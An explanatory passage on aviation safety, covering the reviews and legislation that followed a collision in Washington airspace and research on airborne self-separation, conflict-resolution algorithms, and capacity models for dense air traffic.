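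Congress had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study the capital's airspace, and AIN's *Task Group* (2026) describes what their committee reported in November. Over four days of operations that month, tower controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters, and the committee had found the same lapse in recordings from the night of the accident. Controllers who identified a helicopter on radar were not checking the displayed altitude against the one its crew reported, although vertical separation depends on that check.

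The documents also contradicted each other. After the accident, the FAA inserted "should" before every altitude on the helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. The Army's agreement with the FAA, still dated 2007 when the committee wrote its report, makes the same altitudes mandatory unless a controller authorises something else. If the controller assigns no altitude, it is unclear which document the crew should follow. The committee concluded that there were gaps in planning, separation and collision avoidance on the night of the accident.

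The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* adds that the Army's risk assessment before the helicopter's flight did not list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. The committee wants the FAA to publish a full assessment of safety and capacity before Congress allows additional flights at the airport. The condition is sensible because tight spacing between arrivals was one reason controllers sent jets to runway 33.

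New legislation has taken longer. In July, the NTSB was still pressing Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November, negotiators agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, but had not settled the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement among four committees on 7 December.

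The agreed bill sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In and includes reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for high-security missions (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

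ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew much earlier. In an NTSB simulation, it produced spoken alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height. The TCAS advisory the crew received came 19 seconds before the collision and was only "Traffic, traffic". ADS-B In works best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, and the Army helicopter was not doing so because its transponder had the wrong settings. ADS-B In on its own also does not provide instructions to climb or descend, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do while preparing to land.

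## Self-separation: aircraft that resolve conflicts without a controller

The ADS-B In equipment in the US bill would warn crews about nearby aircraft. With more software on board, crews could use the same broadcasts to take over separation from controllers. In the mid-1990s RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, promoted a similar idea called "free flight". Crews would choose their own routes and levels, and controllers would step in only when necessary. Researchers then studied versions with no controller.

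*Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes a self-separation concept that the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed with NASA and the Dutch aviation authority. Each aircraft broadcasts its position, altitude and velocity. A computer in every cockpit predicts conflicts and recommends manoeuvres, and the crew are responsible for separation. Crews can fly straight to their destination and climb gradually as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Ground staff remain responsible only for flow management.

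The main argument for self-separation was capacity. Hoekstra wrote that the method of separation, not the amount of airspace, limits traffic away from airports. Airways concentrate aircraft on a few lines so that one controller can watch them all. When NLR simulated busy Western European traffic on direct routes, with each flight at its best altitude, an aircraft had only about one conflict an hour.

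The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) distinguishes between the goals, information and authority of the people and systems involved. Free flight would give crews information that only controllers have had, and the authority to act on it. The controller's goals are harder to move to the cockpit, because a crew looks for the best route for its own flight, while a controller has to consider every flight.

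### The controllers' objections

In its 2003 paper, IFATCA objected to shared responsibility on legal grounds, arguing that controllers must not be liable for decisions they did not make or instructions they did not give. Transferring all responsibility for separation to the crew avoids most of this problem, because it is then always clear who is responsible. *iFly Publishable Final Activity Report* (Blom and Klompstra, 2012) describes such a transfer as one of the most promising ideas in air traffic management. But the objection still applies during any transition, when some aircraft separate themselves and others rely on a controller.

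IFATCA also argued that a controller cannot always take control back. If crews have been using a smaller separation minimum than the controller's screen can show, the controller may not be able to tell which aircraft is on which side. Helping one crew in difficulty could also distract the controller from many other flights.

Hoekstra's design, published a year before IFATCA's paper, gives aircraft several ways to resolve a conflict without help from ground control. Each of the two aircraft can resolve it alone, either horizontally or vertically, so there are normally four solutions. If all four fail, the crews can talk by radio, and TCAS remains as a backup. These safeguards work well when one crew or aircraft has a problem, but are weaker against a fault that affects everyone, such as the loss of satellite positioning over a whole region. Controllers could hardly take over traffic that had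 grown well beyond what they can handle.

IFATCA's third objection concerned the crew's workload. Someone whose only task is separation might safely use a smaller separation minimum than a crew also flying the aircraft, so self-separation would not automatically increase capacity. Crews would also have to keep track of closed airspace, forecast storms and equipment repairs. IFATCA accepted that crews could take on some separation tasks, but said the benefits "must not be assumed, and must be proven".

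NLR had already tested the workload by putting airline pilots in a flight simulator with three times the average Western European traffic. The researchers then tripled the conflict rate again, to nine an hour. Hoekstra concluded that crews could manage this safely and that the crews found it acceptable.

### Changing velocity to push two aircraft apart

Hoekstra's software uses a method called modified voltage potential, named by analogy with electric charges. In the simplest version, every aircraft repels every other, and each destination attracts its own aircraft. That version does not guarantee a minimum distance, and it makes crews avoid aircraft that were never going to come close. In 1994, Martin Eby of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed a more practical version in which only aircraft in conflict repel each other, with the repulsion calculated from their predicted positions when they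 are closest.

Let **d** be the vector from the other aircraft to one's own at the closest point, *t* the time until then, and *R* the separation minimum. The aircraft will be too close by

$$s = R-|\mathbf{d}| .$$

The shortest way to make up this shortfall is to move a distance *s* in the direction of **d**. The aircraft has a time *t* in which to do it, so it needs an extra velocity of

$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \frac{s}{t}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|} .$$

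Suppose flights A and B apply this rule five minutes before their closest point. They are going to miss by 2.83 miles, so *s* is 2.17 miles and each needs to change its velocity by 0.43 miles a minute, or 26 knots. With one axis along A's track and the other along B's, as before, the results are:

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| **d**, in miles | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) |
| Change of velocity, miles a minute | (0.31, 0.31) | (−0.31, −0.31) |
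| Turn | 2.1° right | 2.3° right |
| Change of speed | 19 knots faster | 18 knots slower |

Flight A speeds up as it crosses and turns away from flight B, while flight B slows down and passes farther behind. The crews exchange no messages about the manoeuvre. Both computers use the same two predicted positions, and the vector from B to A is the opposite of the vector from A to B. The two velocity changes are therefore opposite, and each adds to the other's effect.

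Each computer calculates its manoeuvre as if the other aircraft will do nothing. If both crews completed their manoeuvres, the aircraft would pass just over 7 miles apart. In practice the crews can stop as soon as the predicted conflict disappears, after each aircraft has turned about 1 degree and changed speed by about 9 knots. If flight A did not react, flight B's full manoeuvre would fall only 22 feet short of the required 5 miles of separation, because the new velocity slightly shifts the point of closest approach. Rahman and colleagues use a version of the formula that corrects for this.

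When an aircraft has several conflicts, the software adds the velocity changes together. The formula fails if **d** is zero, because the two aircraft are then heading for the same point and there is no direction in which to push them. If they are on an exact head-on collision course at the same altitude, Hoekstra's software instructs both crews to turn right.

He chose a look-ahead time of five minutes. A longer one added little benefit and could cause unnecessary manoeuvres. With less than about three minutes, two airliners meeting head-on could not turn away gently enough to keep passengers comfortable.

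### Errors in position and speed

The method depends on accurate broadcasts. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues calculated how broadcast errors affect it for drones with a separation minimum of 50 metres and a look-ahead time of 15 seconds. They assumed that 95 per cent of position errors were under 30 metres.

When a loss of separation was exactly 15 seconds away, the software detected the conflict in an average of 47 per cent of cases with position errors and 48 per cent with speed errors. The rate is close to half because an error is about equally likely to make the loss of separation appear slightly earlier or slightly later than the 15-second limit. It is slightly below half because in a few cases the error makes the aircraft appear to stay separated.

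The software repeats the test with each new broadcast, so a conflict that it misses once will usually be found a second or two later. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of detection at attempt *i*, the chance of missing the conflict every time is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) .$$

For two drones due to pass 45 metres apart, this came to 0.32 per cent with a look-ahead time of 5 seconds and 0.03 per cent with 7 seconds. The true figures are probably higher, because the formula treats the errors as independent, and errors in satellite-derived positions often last for many seconds.

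Airliners are much less sensitive to such errors. Thirty metres is 60 per cent of the drones' minimum but only 0.3 per cent of the airliners' 5 nautical miles. A speed error of 1 metre a second adds up to 15 metres over the drones' look-ahead time, or 30 per cent of their minimum, and to 300 metres over the airliners' five minutes, or about 3 per cent of theirs.

Rahman and colleagues also compared modified voltage potential with a method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to escape the conflict. They tested drones on collision courses whose headings differed by only 2 degrees, with position errors. Modified voltage potential kept more than 98 per cent of the pairs over 50 metres apart, while the smallest-change method left about 96 per cent too close. The smallest change takes the aircraft only just out of the conflict, so a small error can put it back. The two methods performed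 similarly when the headings differed by 30 degrees.

### Planned turns and level-offs

A state-based method makes errors even when its data are perfect. If a planned turn would remove a conflict, the method still gives a warning, and both crews may manoeuvre unnecessarily.

Missed conflicts are more dangerous. Suppose flight E is flying alongside flight B, 10 miles away at the same level and speed, and its route turns 30 degrees towards flight B. While they fly in parallel, a state-based method finds no conflict. Once flight E has turned, only 78 seconds remain before they lose separation.

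An intent-based method can find this conflict before the turn if flight E broadcasts its plans. Hoekstra compares four levels of detail:

| Data broadcast | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity only | Simple, with frequent updates; easy to add to older aircraft | Misses conflicts that a planned turn or level-off will cause |
| Autopilot settings | Include a selected heading or level | Add little when the autopilot is following the stored route |
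| Next change of trajectory | Needs much less data than a full route | Value depends on how far away the change is |
| Full stored route | Accurate over a long look-ahead time | Wrong when the crew leave the route; slower updates; computers from different makers may be incompatible |

*iFly in BlueSky* (Van Baardwijk, 2026) describes a full route message, in which the aircraft sends the time, position and altitude of each point where its trajectory changes, with codes for the start of a turn or climb. Airliners cut the corner at a turning point, so the message describes each turn with three points.

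Broadcast plans can be wrong. The stored route is reliable only while the autopilot follows it, and a crew may select a level just as a reminder to do something else. If flight E broadcasts a turn away from flight B but flies straight on, an intent-based method may miss a real conflict. Such a method therefore has to check whether aircraft are following their plans and needs a state-based method as a backup.

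Hoekstra tried to do without broadcast plans. In his first simulator trials, turns and level-offs caused sudden alerts, and crews radioed each other to ask what they intended. He then added a rule that no aircraft may change its course or speed in a way that creates a conflict within the look-ahead time. Coloured bands on the cockpit displays mark the headings, speeds and vertical rates that would break the rule. Flight E's crew would see a band across their new heading and have to delay the turn.

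The rule makes the manoeuvring aircraft responsible, but it also restricts some safe flights. Flight D, climbing at 2,000 feet a minute towards level 340, would come within 1,000 feet of flight B's altitude only if it failed to level off. The software ignores the planned level-off, so if the horizontal paths also meet, a five-minute look-ahead could restrict flight D's climb from as low as level 240. Hoekstra accepted this because he thought crews should know when they are heading towards another aircraft.

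### When to return to the route

Hoekstra's manoeuvre keeps flight B away from flight A but does not bring it back to its route. If flight B returns too early, it recreates the conflict. Suppose flight A holds its course and flight B makes the whole change of velocity. If flight B goes back to its original heading and speed after a time *τ*, the new miss distance will be

$$d_{\text{return}} = |\mathbf{d}|+\frac{s\tau}{t} .$$

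If flight B turned back after two of the five minutes, the flights would pass 3.7 miles apart, and after four minutes, 4.6 miles apart. The distance reaches 5 miles only when *τ* equals *t*, at the closest point. The warning on the display disappears as soon as flight B changes course, so the crew may believe the conflict is resolved several minutes before they can safely turn back. An autopilot that returned to the original course whenever the warning disappeared could turn back and forth until the aircraft had passed each other.

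The computer therefore has to test the return before the crew begin it. Let **r** be the present position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **v**′ the relative velocity they would have after the turn back. The return is safe if **r**·**v**′ is zero or more, which means the distance between them will not shrink, or if the closest-point formula gives a miss distance of at least 5 miles. The return must pass one of these tests for every nearby flight. On Hoekstra's display, the crew can wait until no band covers the heading back to their route.

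### NASA's airborne planner

NASA combined both kinds of prediction in a research program called the Autonomous Operations Planner. *Airborne Tactical Intent-Based Conflict Resolution Capability*, by Wing, Vivona and Roscoe, describes the planner's three methods for resolving conflicts.

The strategic method, which is the normal choice, changes the route in the flight management computer to avoid all known traffic and closed airspace, and includes the return to the original route. The software checks the new route for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It adds a margin around every predicted trajectory to allow for errors, and usually offers the crew one sideways and one vertical solution.

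The tactical method recommends a heading, a level or a vertical rate. It still uses other aircraft's plans and avoids all nearby traffic, but it leaves out the route back, which the software calculates once the aircraft is safe. It tests headings one degree at a time, up to 60 degrees to one side and then the other, until it finds a safe one. Crews need this method when they are steering around storms and cannot keep reprogramming the flight computer. The planner also uses it when there is too little time for a complete route.

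The state-based method runs separately and deals only with the nearest threat. Because it ignores plans, it still works when another aircraft has broadcast an incorrect one. It overrides the other two only when a loss of separation is very close, though NASA had not yet set the exact time threshold.

The planner shows the conflict first to the crew that should move. Its right-of-way rules resemble those for ships and for pilots flying by sight. Flight B has flight A on its right, so flight B gives way.

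| Minutes before loss of separation: flight B | Flight A | What the crew should do | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | May act | Strategic, or tactical if the crew are already steering by selected headings or levels |
| 7 | 5 | Must act | The same |
| 5 | 4 | Must act | Tactical |

If flight B's crew act in the first three minutes, flight A's crew never receive a warning. If flight B's crew do nothing, flight A's crew still have time to resolve the conflict. The delay in warning flight A lets the two crews avoid manoeuvring at the same time without negotiating.

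Self-separating crews must always give way to aircraft under a controller, which partly answers IFATCA's objection about liability. A TCAS order overrides the planner, but NASA had not yet worked out how to stop the two from giving the crew conflicting guidance.

### Sixteen pilots and two modes

In *Use of Traffic Intent Information by Autonomous Aircraft in Constrained Operations*, Wing, Barmore and Krishnamurthy tested whether pilots benefit from knowing other aircraft's plans. In tactical mode, the software used only position and velocity, looked five minutes ahead, and recommended a heading or vertical speed. In strategic mode, it also used broadcast routes, looked eight minutes ahead, and offered a complete new route.

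Sixteen airline pilots each flew 12 cruise scenarios, for 192 runs in all. Traffic was at roughly the 1997 level in half the runs and three times as heavy in the rest. The pilots also had to avoid closed airspace and storms and reach a given point on time.

Strategic mode was most useful when the other aircraft was about to turn away. The display showed that no action was necessary, and most pilots waited. In tactical mode, most of them manoeuvred at once, although the conflict would have disappeared after about a minute and a half. In heavy traffic, several of these unnecessary manoeuvres caused new conflicts.

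Extra distance flown, peak workload and the rate of secondary conflicts were about the same in both modes. Workload hardly rose when traffic tripled, which is consistent with Hoekstra's findings. But the pilots did not use strategic mode as its designers intended. In the scenarios with the longest warning, they added their own headings or level changes in almost two-thirds of the strategic runs, even though the software had offered a complete route. The pilots had little time to practise beforehand, and the software could not yet offer vertical solutions. Some returned to their route too soon and had to solve the same conflict again.

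Two runs ended in a loss of separation, both in light traffic. In the tactical run, the pilot turned right into a gap between two aircraft, and both then turned towards him. The safe range of headings had been 23 degrees wide and closed within 25 seconds. Those two turns would have broken Hoekstra's rule, but the other aircraft were scripted and could not follow it.

In the strategic run, the pilot had set the display to hide traffic more than 3,000 feet above or below. He began to descend towards a climbing aircraft that he could not see. For four minutes, a band on the vertical speed display had warned against a descent. The other aircraft had broadcast that it would level off well below him, but it did not.

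The two losses in 192 runs cannot be used to estimate the risk in service, because every scenario contained a planned conflict. The traffic was also scripted, so no two pilots had to resolve a conflict together, and the experiment tested the displays better than it tested cooperation between crews.

### The A3 simulations

Pilots cannot fly enough simulator hours to measure very rare failures, so European researchers used computer models in the iFly project (2007 to 2011) and in later studies. In their concept, Autonomous Aircraft Advanced (A3), every aircraft has the necessary equipment and no controller helps. Blom and Bakker (2017) describe its two layers in *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*.

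The planning layer looks for conflicts between broadcast trajectories 10 minutes ahead. The aircraft with less distance left to fly has priority. The other calculates a new trajectory that is free of conflicts for 15 minutes and broadcasts it. If it cannot find one, it chooses the trajectory that comes closest to the required separation and broadcasts a flag that raises its priority, so that other aircraft have to make room.

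The tactical layer deals with conflicts less than three minutes away. Both aircraft must change heading. They find a safe heading by ruling out the velocities that would lead to a conflict, much as controllers do with the display at Maastricht.

In the search Van Baardwijk describes, the planning layer tries turns of up to 60 degrees in 1-degree steps, and for each one it tries different times for the turn back. The detour must not exceed 15 miles. A tactical manoeuvre does not include a turn back, so the planning layer calculates one while the tactical layer works on the immediate problem, and the crew receive it next.

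In Blom and Bakker's main test, eight simulated aircraft flew in random directions at the same level, inside a square 62 miles wide. Copies of the square surrounded it, so that traffic continued in every direction. Traffic was about three times as dense as in one of Europe's busiest en route sectors in 2005. The model included equipment failures, slow crews, differences between an aircraft's actual plan and the version other aircraft had, and errors of up to 60 knots in the wind forecast. The researchers used a method that concentrates computing time on the rare runs in which things go wrong.

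The researchers measured how often aircraft came within various distances of each other. Even with the worst wind error, aircraft passed within 3.3 miles of each other less often than a reference value for current air traffic control. The wind error reduced separation by about 1 mile, compared with 3 miles in an earlier study of a planning layer alone. The risk of the closest passes depended mostly on the failure rates the researchers assumed for navigation and radio equipment, so the estimate of collision risk is only as reliable as those rates.

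Blom and Bakker list three favourable "emergent behaviours", meaning results of the interaction between aircraft that the designers had not expected:

- The two layers together handled very dense traffic safely.
- Planned trajectories did not need extra spacing. The tactical layer corrected errors well enough for planners to use the 5-mile minimum itself.
- Safety did not suddenly collapse when the researchers raised traffic to extreme levels.

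The planning layer was essential. When the researchers blocked the broadcast of planned trajectories, very close passes became far more common. A3 therefore needs these broadcasts, though other designs may need them less. Hoekstra found that crews could manage without them, but that system looked five minutes ahead, whereas A3's tactical layer looks only three minutes ahead and normally predicts conflicts from the broadcast trajectories.

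Van Baardwijk compared A3 with modified voltage potential in the same simulator at three levels of traffic. A3 had far fewer conflicts and losses of separation, but when aircraft did lose separation under A3, they came closer together. Modified voltage potential added more flying time because it slows aircraft down, while A3 took them farther from their routes. Van Baardwijk credits the broadcast plans for A3's better safety. They probably helped, but A3 also looked twice as far ahead and had two layers instead of one. The simulation also assumed that every aircraft always received the others' latest plans.

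### The same design on the ground

Blom and Bakker also moved A3's software from the aircraft to a control centre. They expected the benefits of having one system with all the data, which could solve several conflicts together, to make up for the extra communication with crews. Their first ground version performed far worse than A3. A separate team improved it by making the computer finish its calculations before contacting anyone, send the most urgent instructions first, and send tactical instructions without waiting for a controller's approval.

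The improved version still had too many close passes, typically when a pilot took much longer than the average 5.7 seconds to respond. The researchers then increased the planned spacing from 5 miles to 6 and made the software recheck short-term conflicts every 5 seconds instead of every 15. After these and other changes, this version could safely handle much more traffic than today's system, but it was still less safe than A3.

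Under A3, if flight B's transmitter fails, flight A cannot detect flight B, but flight B still receives flight A's position and can avoid it. In the ground version, the same failure makes the control centre lose track of flight B, so it cannot separate the two aircraft. Some ground and airborne equipment would therefore have to be orders of magnitude more reliable in the ground version than under A3.

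This comparison understates how well the ground version would perform in real operations, because the model left out the control centre's radar and voice radio. A controller today could often still find flight B on radar and call its crew.

| | A3 | Improved ground version |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions per aircraft per hour, accurate wind forecast | 11 | 12 |
| The same, 60-knot wind error | 33 | 28 |
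| Distance lost to detours, accurate wind forecast | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| The same, 60-knot wind error | 3.0% | 6.7% |

The ground version was more efficient when the forecast was right, but A3 was more efficient when it was badly wrong. Under A3, a large wind error would give each crew about 30 resolutions an hour to check and carry out. Hoekstra's pilots had coped with nine conflicts an hour, so IFATCA's objection about workload remains unresolved at the traffic levels where A3 would be most useful. The ground version would move part of that work to controllers. Even with a perfect forecast, a controller responsible for 17 aircraft would have to approve about three new trajectories a minute.

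## How resolving one conflict causes others

A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another, as flight B's 21-second dogleg did at its later crossing with flight C. In light traffic this is rare, because the aircraft usually moves into empty airspace. In heavy traffic, new conflicts can appear faster than crews or controllers resolve existing ones. How soon that happens depends first on how many conflicts the traffic would have if nobody intervened.

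### Counting conflicts in random traffic

Suppose *N* aircraft fly straight at one level, from random positions and in random directions, over an area *A*. They form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Seen from one aircraft, another moves at their relative speed, and in a time *T* it covers that speed times *T*. The two will come closer than the separation minimum *S* if the second aircraft starts inside a strip that is 2*S* wide and as long as that distance. The chance of this is the area of the strip divided by *A*. If *V* is the mean relative speed of all the pairs, the expected number of conflicts is

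$$C = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{2SVT}{A} .$$

Researchers call this a gas model, because the same reasoning counts collisions between the molecules of a gas.

Take a square 200 miles wide in which every aircraft flies at 480 knots. For completely random directions, the mean relative speed is 4/π times the aircraft's own speed, or 611 knots. With a 5-mile minimum, the chance that a given pair has a conflict in ten minutes is

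$$\frac{2\times5\times611\times\frac{1}{6}}{40{,}000} = 0.0255 .$$

| Aircraft | Pairs | Expected conflicts in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.9 |

Each doubling of traffic roughly quadruples the number of conflicts. A controller responsible for the whole square would have four times as many to resolve, while each crew would have only about twice as many. This is one reason researchers expected self-separation to cope better with growth.

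Sunil (2019), in *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control*, extended the formula to climbing and descending aircraft, and its predictions closely matched simulations of evenly spread traffic. The basic formula was much less accurate when traffic bunched along popular routes and levels, as real traffic does. Uneven headings reduced its accuracy less, and differences in speed hardly affected it. Sunil restored most of the accuracy by calculating the effect of the uneven traffic numerically.

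### Why direction matters

Two aircraft at the same speed *u*, with headings that differ by an angle Δ, have a relative speed of 2*u* sin(Δ/2). A planner can therefore reduce conflicts without removing any flights, by putting aircraft that fly in similar directions at the same level. If headings are spread evenly over a range α, measured in radians, Sunil's formula for the mean relative speed is

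$$V = \frac{8u}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{2}{\alpha}\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}\right).$$

| Range of headings at one level | Mean relative speed at 480 knots | Conflicts compared with random headings |
|---|---|---|
| 360° | 611 knots | 100% |
| 180° | 444 knots | 73% |
| 90° | 244 knots | 40% |
| 45° | 125 knots | 20% |

The second row corresponds to the ordinary odd-even level rule, which leaves flights A and B both at level 350. Ranges of 90 or 45 degrees would put them at different levels.

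The table assumes the same number of aircraft at each level and includes only cruising flights, but aircraft also have to climb and descend through levels used by traffic in other directions. In Sunil's simulations with narrow heading ranges, most of the remaining conflicts involved a climbing or descending aircraft, so narrowing the ranges further would change the total less than the table suggests.

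### The domino effect parameter

To measure the effect of resolution on the number of conflicts, researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with resolution switched off and once with it on. The domino effect parameter is

$$D = \frac{C_{\text{on}}}{C_{\text{off}}}-1 .$$

*The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity* (Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) credits the measure to a 2001 study by Krozel and colleagues.

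In a small example with flights A, B and C, there is one conflict without resolution, between A and B, and B later passes safely 60 seconds ahead of C. With resolution, the conflict between A and B still counts, because someone has to detect it before resolving it. B's dogleg then causes a second conflict, with C, so *D* is 2/1 − 1 = 1.

If flight B were instead due 45 seconds behind flight C, less than the required 53 seconds, there would be two conflicts without resolution. The dogleg that resolves the first conflict delays flight B by 21 seconds, which widens the gap to 66 seconds and prevents the conflict with flight C. *D* is then 1/2 − 1 = −0.5.

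A negative value therefore means that manoeuvres prevent more later conflicts than they cause, and a positive value means the opposite. A positive value does not show that aircraft are losing separation, because crews may resolve all the extra conflicts, though doing so adds work and lengthens flights.

### Longer detours and longer look-ahead times

Detours add conflicts because they keep aircraft in the air for longer. In Blom and Bakker's A3 simulations, detours lengthened flights by 3.3 per cent when the wind forecast was accurate. If flights depart at the same rate, about 3.3 per cent more aircraft will be in the air at any moment. The number of conflicts is proportional to the square of the number of aircraft, so it rises by about 6.7 per cent, and some of the additional conflicts will require further detours.

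A longer look-ahead time increases the number of conflicts that each manoeuvre can cause. Before a turn, the software has already counted the conflicts along the old track, as far ahead as it looks. After the turn it searches a new strip of airspace, and any conflicts there are additional. In the worst case, the new strip does not overlap the old one and the software chooses it without checking for other traffic. With a look-ahead time *t*, each manoeuvre then causes an average of

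$$q = (N-1)\,\frac{2SVt}{A}$$

new conflicts. If one aircraft manoeuvres to resolve each of these, it causes another *q* conflicts, and so on. Each original conflict grows into a total of 1 + *q* + *q*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *q*) as long as *q* is less than 1. The domino effect parameter is therefore

$$D = \frac{q}{1-q} .$$

For random traffic in the 200-mile square, this gives:

| Aircraft | *D*, looking 5 minutes ahead | *D*, looking 10 minutes ahead |
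|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.99 | More than 100 |

With a 10-minute look-ahead time, *q* reaches 1 at about 40 aircraft, and the chain of conflicts never ends. With a 5-minute look-ahead time, this happens at about 80 aircraft.

Actual methods should do much better than this worst case. After a gentle turn, the aircraft searches mostly the same airspace as before. If only a quarter of the strip is new, the limit is about four times as high. NASA's resolver and A3 also check a new trajectory against other traffic before choosing it, which may explain why Blom and Bakker saw no sudden collapse in safety at extreme traffic levels. Because early turns can be smaller, the best look-ahead time is a compromise that depends on how well the software checks its solutions.

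### Capacity as stability

Sunil defines the capacity of airspace without controllers as the traffic density at which conflict chain reactions spread uncontrollably through the whole airspace, causing *D* to grow without limit.

Simulating traffic at that density takes a lot of computing, so Sunil's method estimates the limit from lighter traffic. It combines measurements of how a particular resolution method behaves with a formula for conflicts when no resolution is used. The estimates agreed well with simulations in which aircraft resolved conflicts using modified voltage potential. The limit was higher when traffic was sorted into levels by heading.

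Sunil's definition of capacity is useful for comparing designs, but it gives a limit much too high for daily operations, because at that capacity every aircraft is permanently in conflict. In the simple chain above, the number of conflicts doubles by the time *q* reaches one half. The simulations also used ideal weather, and storms would leave less room for manoeuvres.

### Four ways to organise the same traffic

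The Metropolis project, which Delft University of Technology led with European Union funding, tested how much structure dense traffic needs. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, earlier work had found that spreading traffic out reduced conflicts in ordinary en route airspace, while many people expected the extreme traffic of future cities to need strict structure. The researchers compared four designs:

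- **Unstructured airspace:** Aircraft fly straight to their destinations at the most fuel-efficient altitude.
- **Layers:** Aircraft also fly straight, but each 300-foot layer is for a 45-degree range of headings. Eight layers cover all directions, and a second set of eight above them serves longer flights.
- **Zones:** Aircraft follow one-way rings around a city centre and one-way radial routes in and out of it, and choose their own altitude.
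- **Tubes:** Aircraft follow a fixed network of tubes, each just large enough for one aircraft, and reserve a time at every junction before take-off.

The simulated vehicles were small personal aircraft that flew an average of 30 miles at an average speed of 120 knots. Between 2,625 and 4,875 of them were in the air at once over 1,600 square nautical miles, or up to three per square mile. The separation minimum was 0.135 miles (250 metres) horizontally and 150 feet vertically.

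In the first three designs, aircraft had perfect data about one another. They used position and velocity to detect conflicts 60 seconds ahead, and resolved them with the modified voltage potential method. In the tubes, aircraft relied entirely on their reserved times. The researchers ran each design at four levels of traffic, with conflict resolution on and off, and simulated more than six million flights.

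| Design | Flights in one hour at the highest demand | Conflicts and losses of separation per flight | *D* in the heaviest traffic | Energy per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | About 22,000 | Low | About 0.5 | Lowest |
| Layers | About 22,000 | Lowest | Negative | Slightly higher |
| Zones | About 22,000 | Much higher | Positive and rising steeply | Higher |
| Tubes | Fewer than the others handled at the second-lowest demand | Much higher | Not applicable | Highest |

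Only the tubes delayed flights before departure. If no route was free, a flight waited in steps of 10 seconds, and the software cancelled it after 30 minutes. Flights that left often had to take much longer routes around junctions that other flights had reserved. The tubes therefore had the most aircraft in the air at once, although they handled the fewest flights.

The other three designs accepted every flight on time. Resolution prevented more than 90 per cent of predicted losses of separation in each design, but some losses remained even in the layers.

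### Why the layers did best

Cruising aircraft in the layers had much lower relative speeds than in the other designs, as the formula predicts. They could also fly straight to their destinations, whereas the rings and radial routes of the zones made traffic converge at intersections. Aircraft in the zones could not turn to resolve a conflict, because the design fixed their horizontal path.

At every traffic level, the layers had fewer conflicts with resolution on than with it off. Sunil suggests that this is because aligned traffic makes manoeuvres more effective. Some of the reduction may instead come from a second function, which the researchers switched on together with resolution. Like the coloured bands on Hoekstra's cockpit displays, this function stopped aircraft from turning into new conflicts. The negative value of *D* reflects both functions, and the experiment cannot show how much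 each contributed.

Aircraft used slightly more energy in layered airspace than in unstructured airspace because they could not always fly at their best altitude. The increase could be larger for airliners. If each level is limited to a 45-degree range of headings and levels are 1,100 feet apart, as in Sunil's later simulations, the same range repeats only every 8,800 feet. A flight might then have to cruise up to 4,400 feet from its best level, or farther if the nearest suitable level is above its ceiling.

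### What limited the tubes

The tubes had many losses of separation although every flight left with a conflict-free plan. The researchers deliberately left the wind, which blew at 12 to 22 knots, out of the planning software to represent forecast errors. An aircraft flying into an unexpected 12-knot headwind falls 250 metres behind its plan in about 40 seconds unless it speeds up, while one with a tailwind gets ahead of its plan. The tubes were packed closely together, and the aircraft had no way to resolve the resulting conflicts.

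In a second experiment, the researchers added up to 32 "rogue" aircraft that flew unpredictably and did not avoid other aircraft. Aircraft in the tubes could now change speed to avoid the rogues, which prevented some losses of separation with them. But the speed changes made them miss their reserved times at later junctions, where they lost separation from other normal aircraft. The tubes had the most losses of separation per flight of the four designs. In the other three, the rogues had no noticeable effect on the total.

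This result shows the main difficulty of adding conflict resolution to precisely timed plans. The software avoided the immediate threat but did not correct the rest of the plan, much as an open vector leaves later crossing times wrong. Wider margins at the junctions would have helped, but would also have lengthened routes or made delays more common.

The experiment was a hard test for planned trajectories because flights in the tubes took the shortest free route, first come, first served, and could not get a new one after take-off. Sunil and colleagues point out that other researchers have had good results with plans that a computer optimises for all the traffic together. The comparison is strong evidence against tight timetables that nobody can revise in the air, but much weaker evidence against planning with wider margins and regular updates.

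### Planning without exact times

Sorting traffic by heading is also a form of planning, but it does not depend on punctuality. Retiming flights A and B barely reduced their risk of conflict because their take-off times were too uncertain. If a rule assigns them different levels based on their headings, they will cross safely in cruise whether they leave on time or an hour late, and planners do not need to know that the two flights will meet.

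A rule that aligns traffic also makes the remaining conflicts easier to resolve, because they develop more slowly. According to CORDIS, Metropolis II, a later project on urban air traffic, again found fewer conflicts when its design aligned traffic, although flights became longer.

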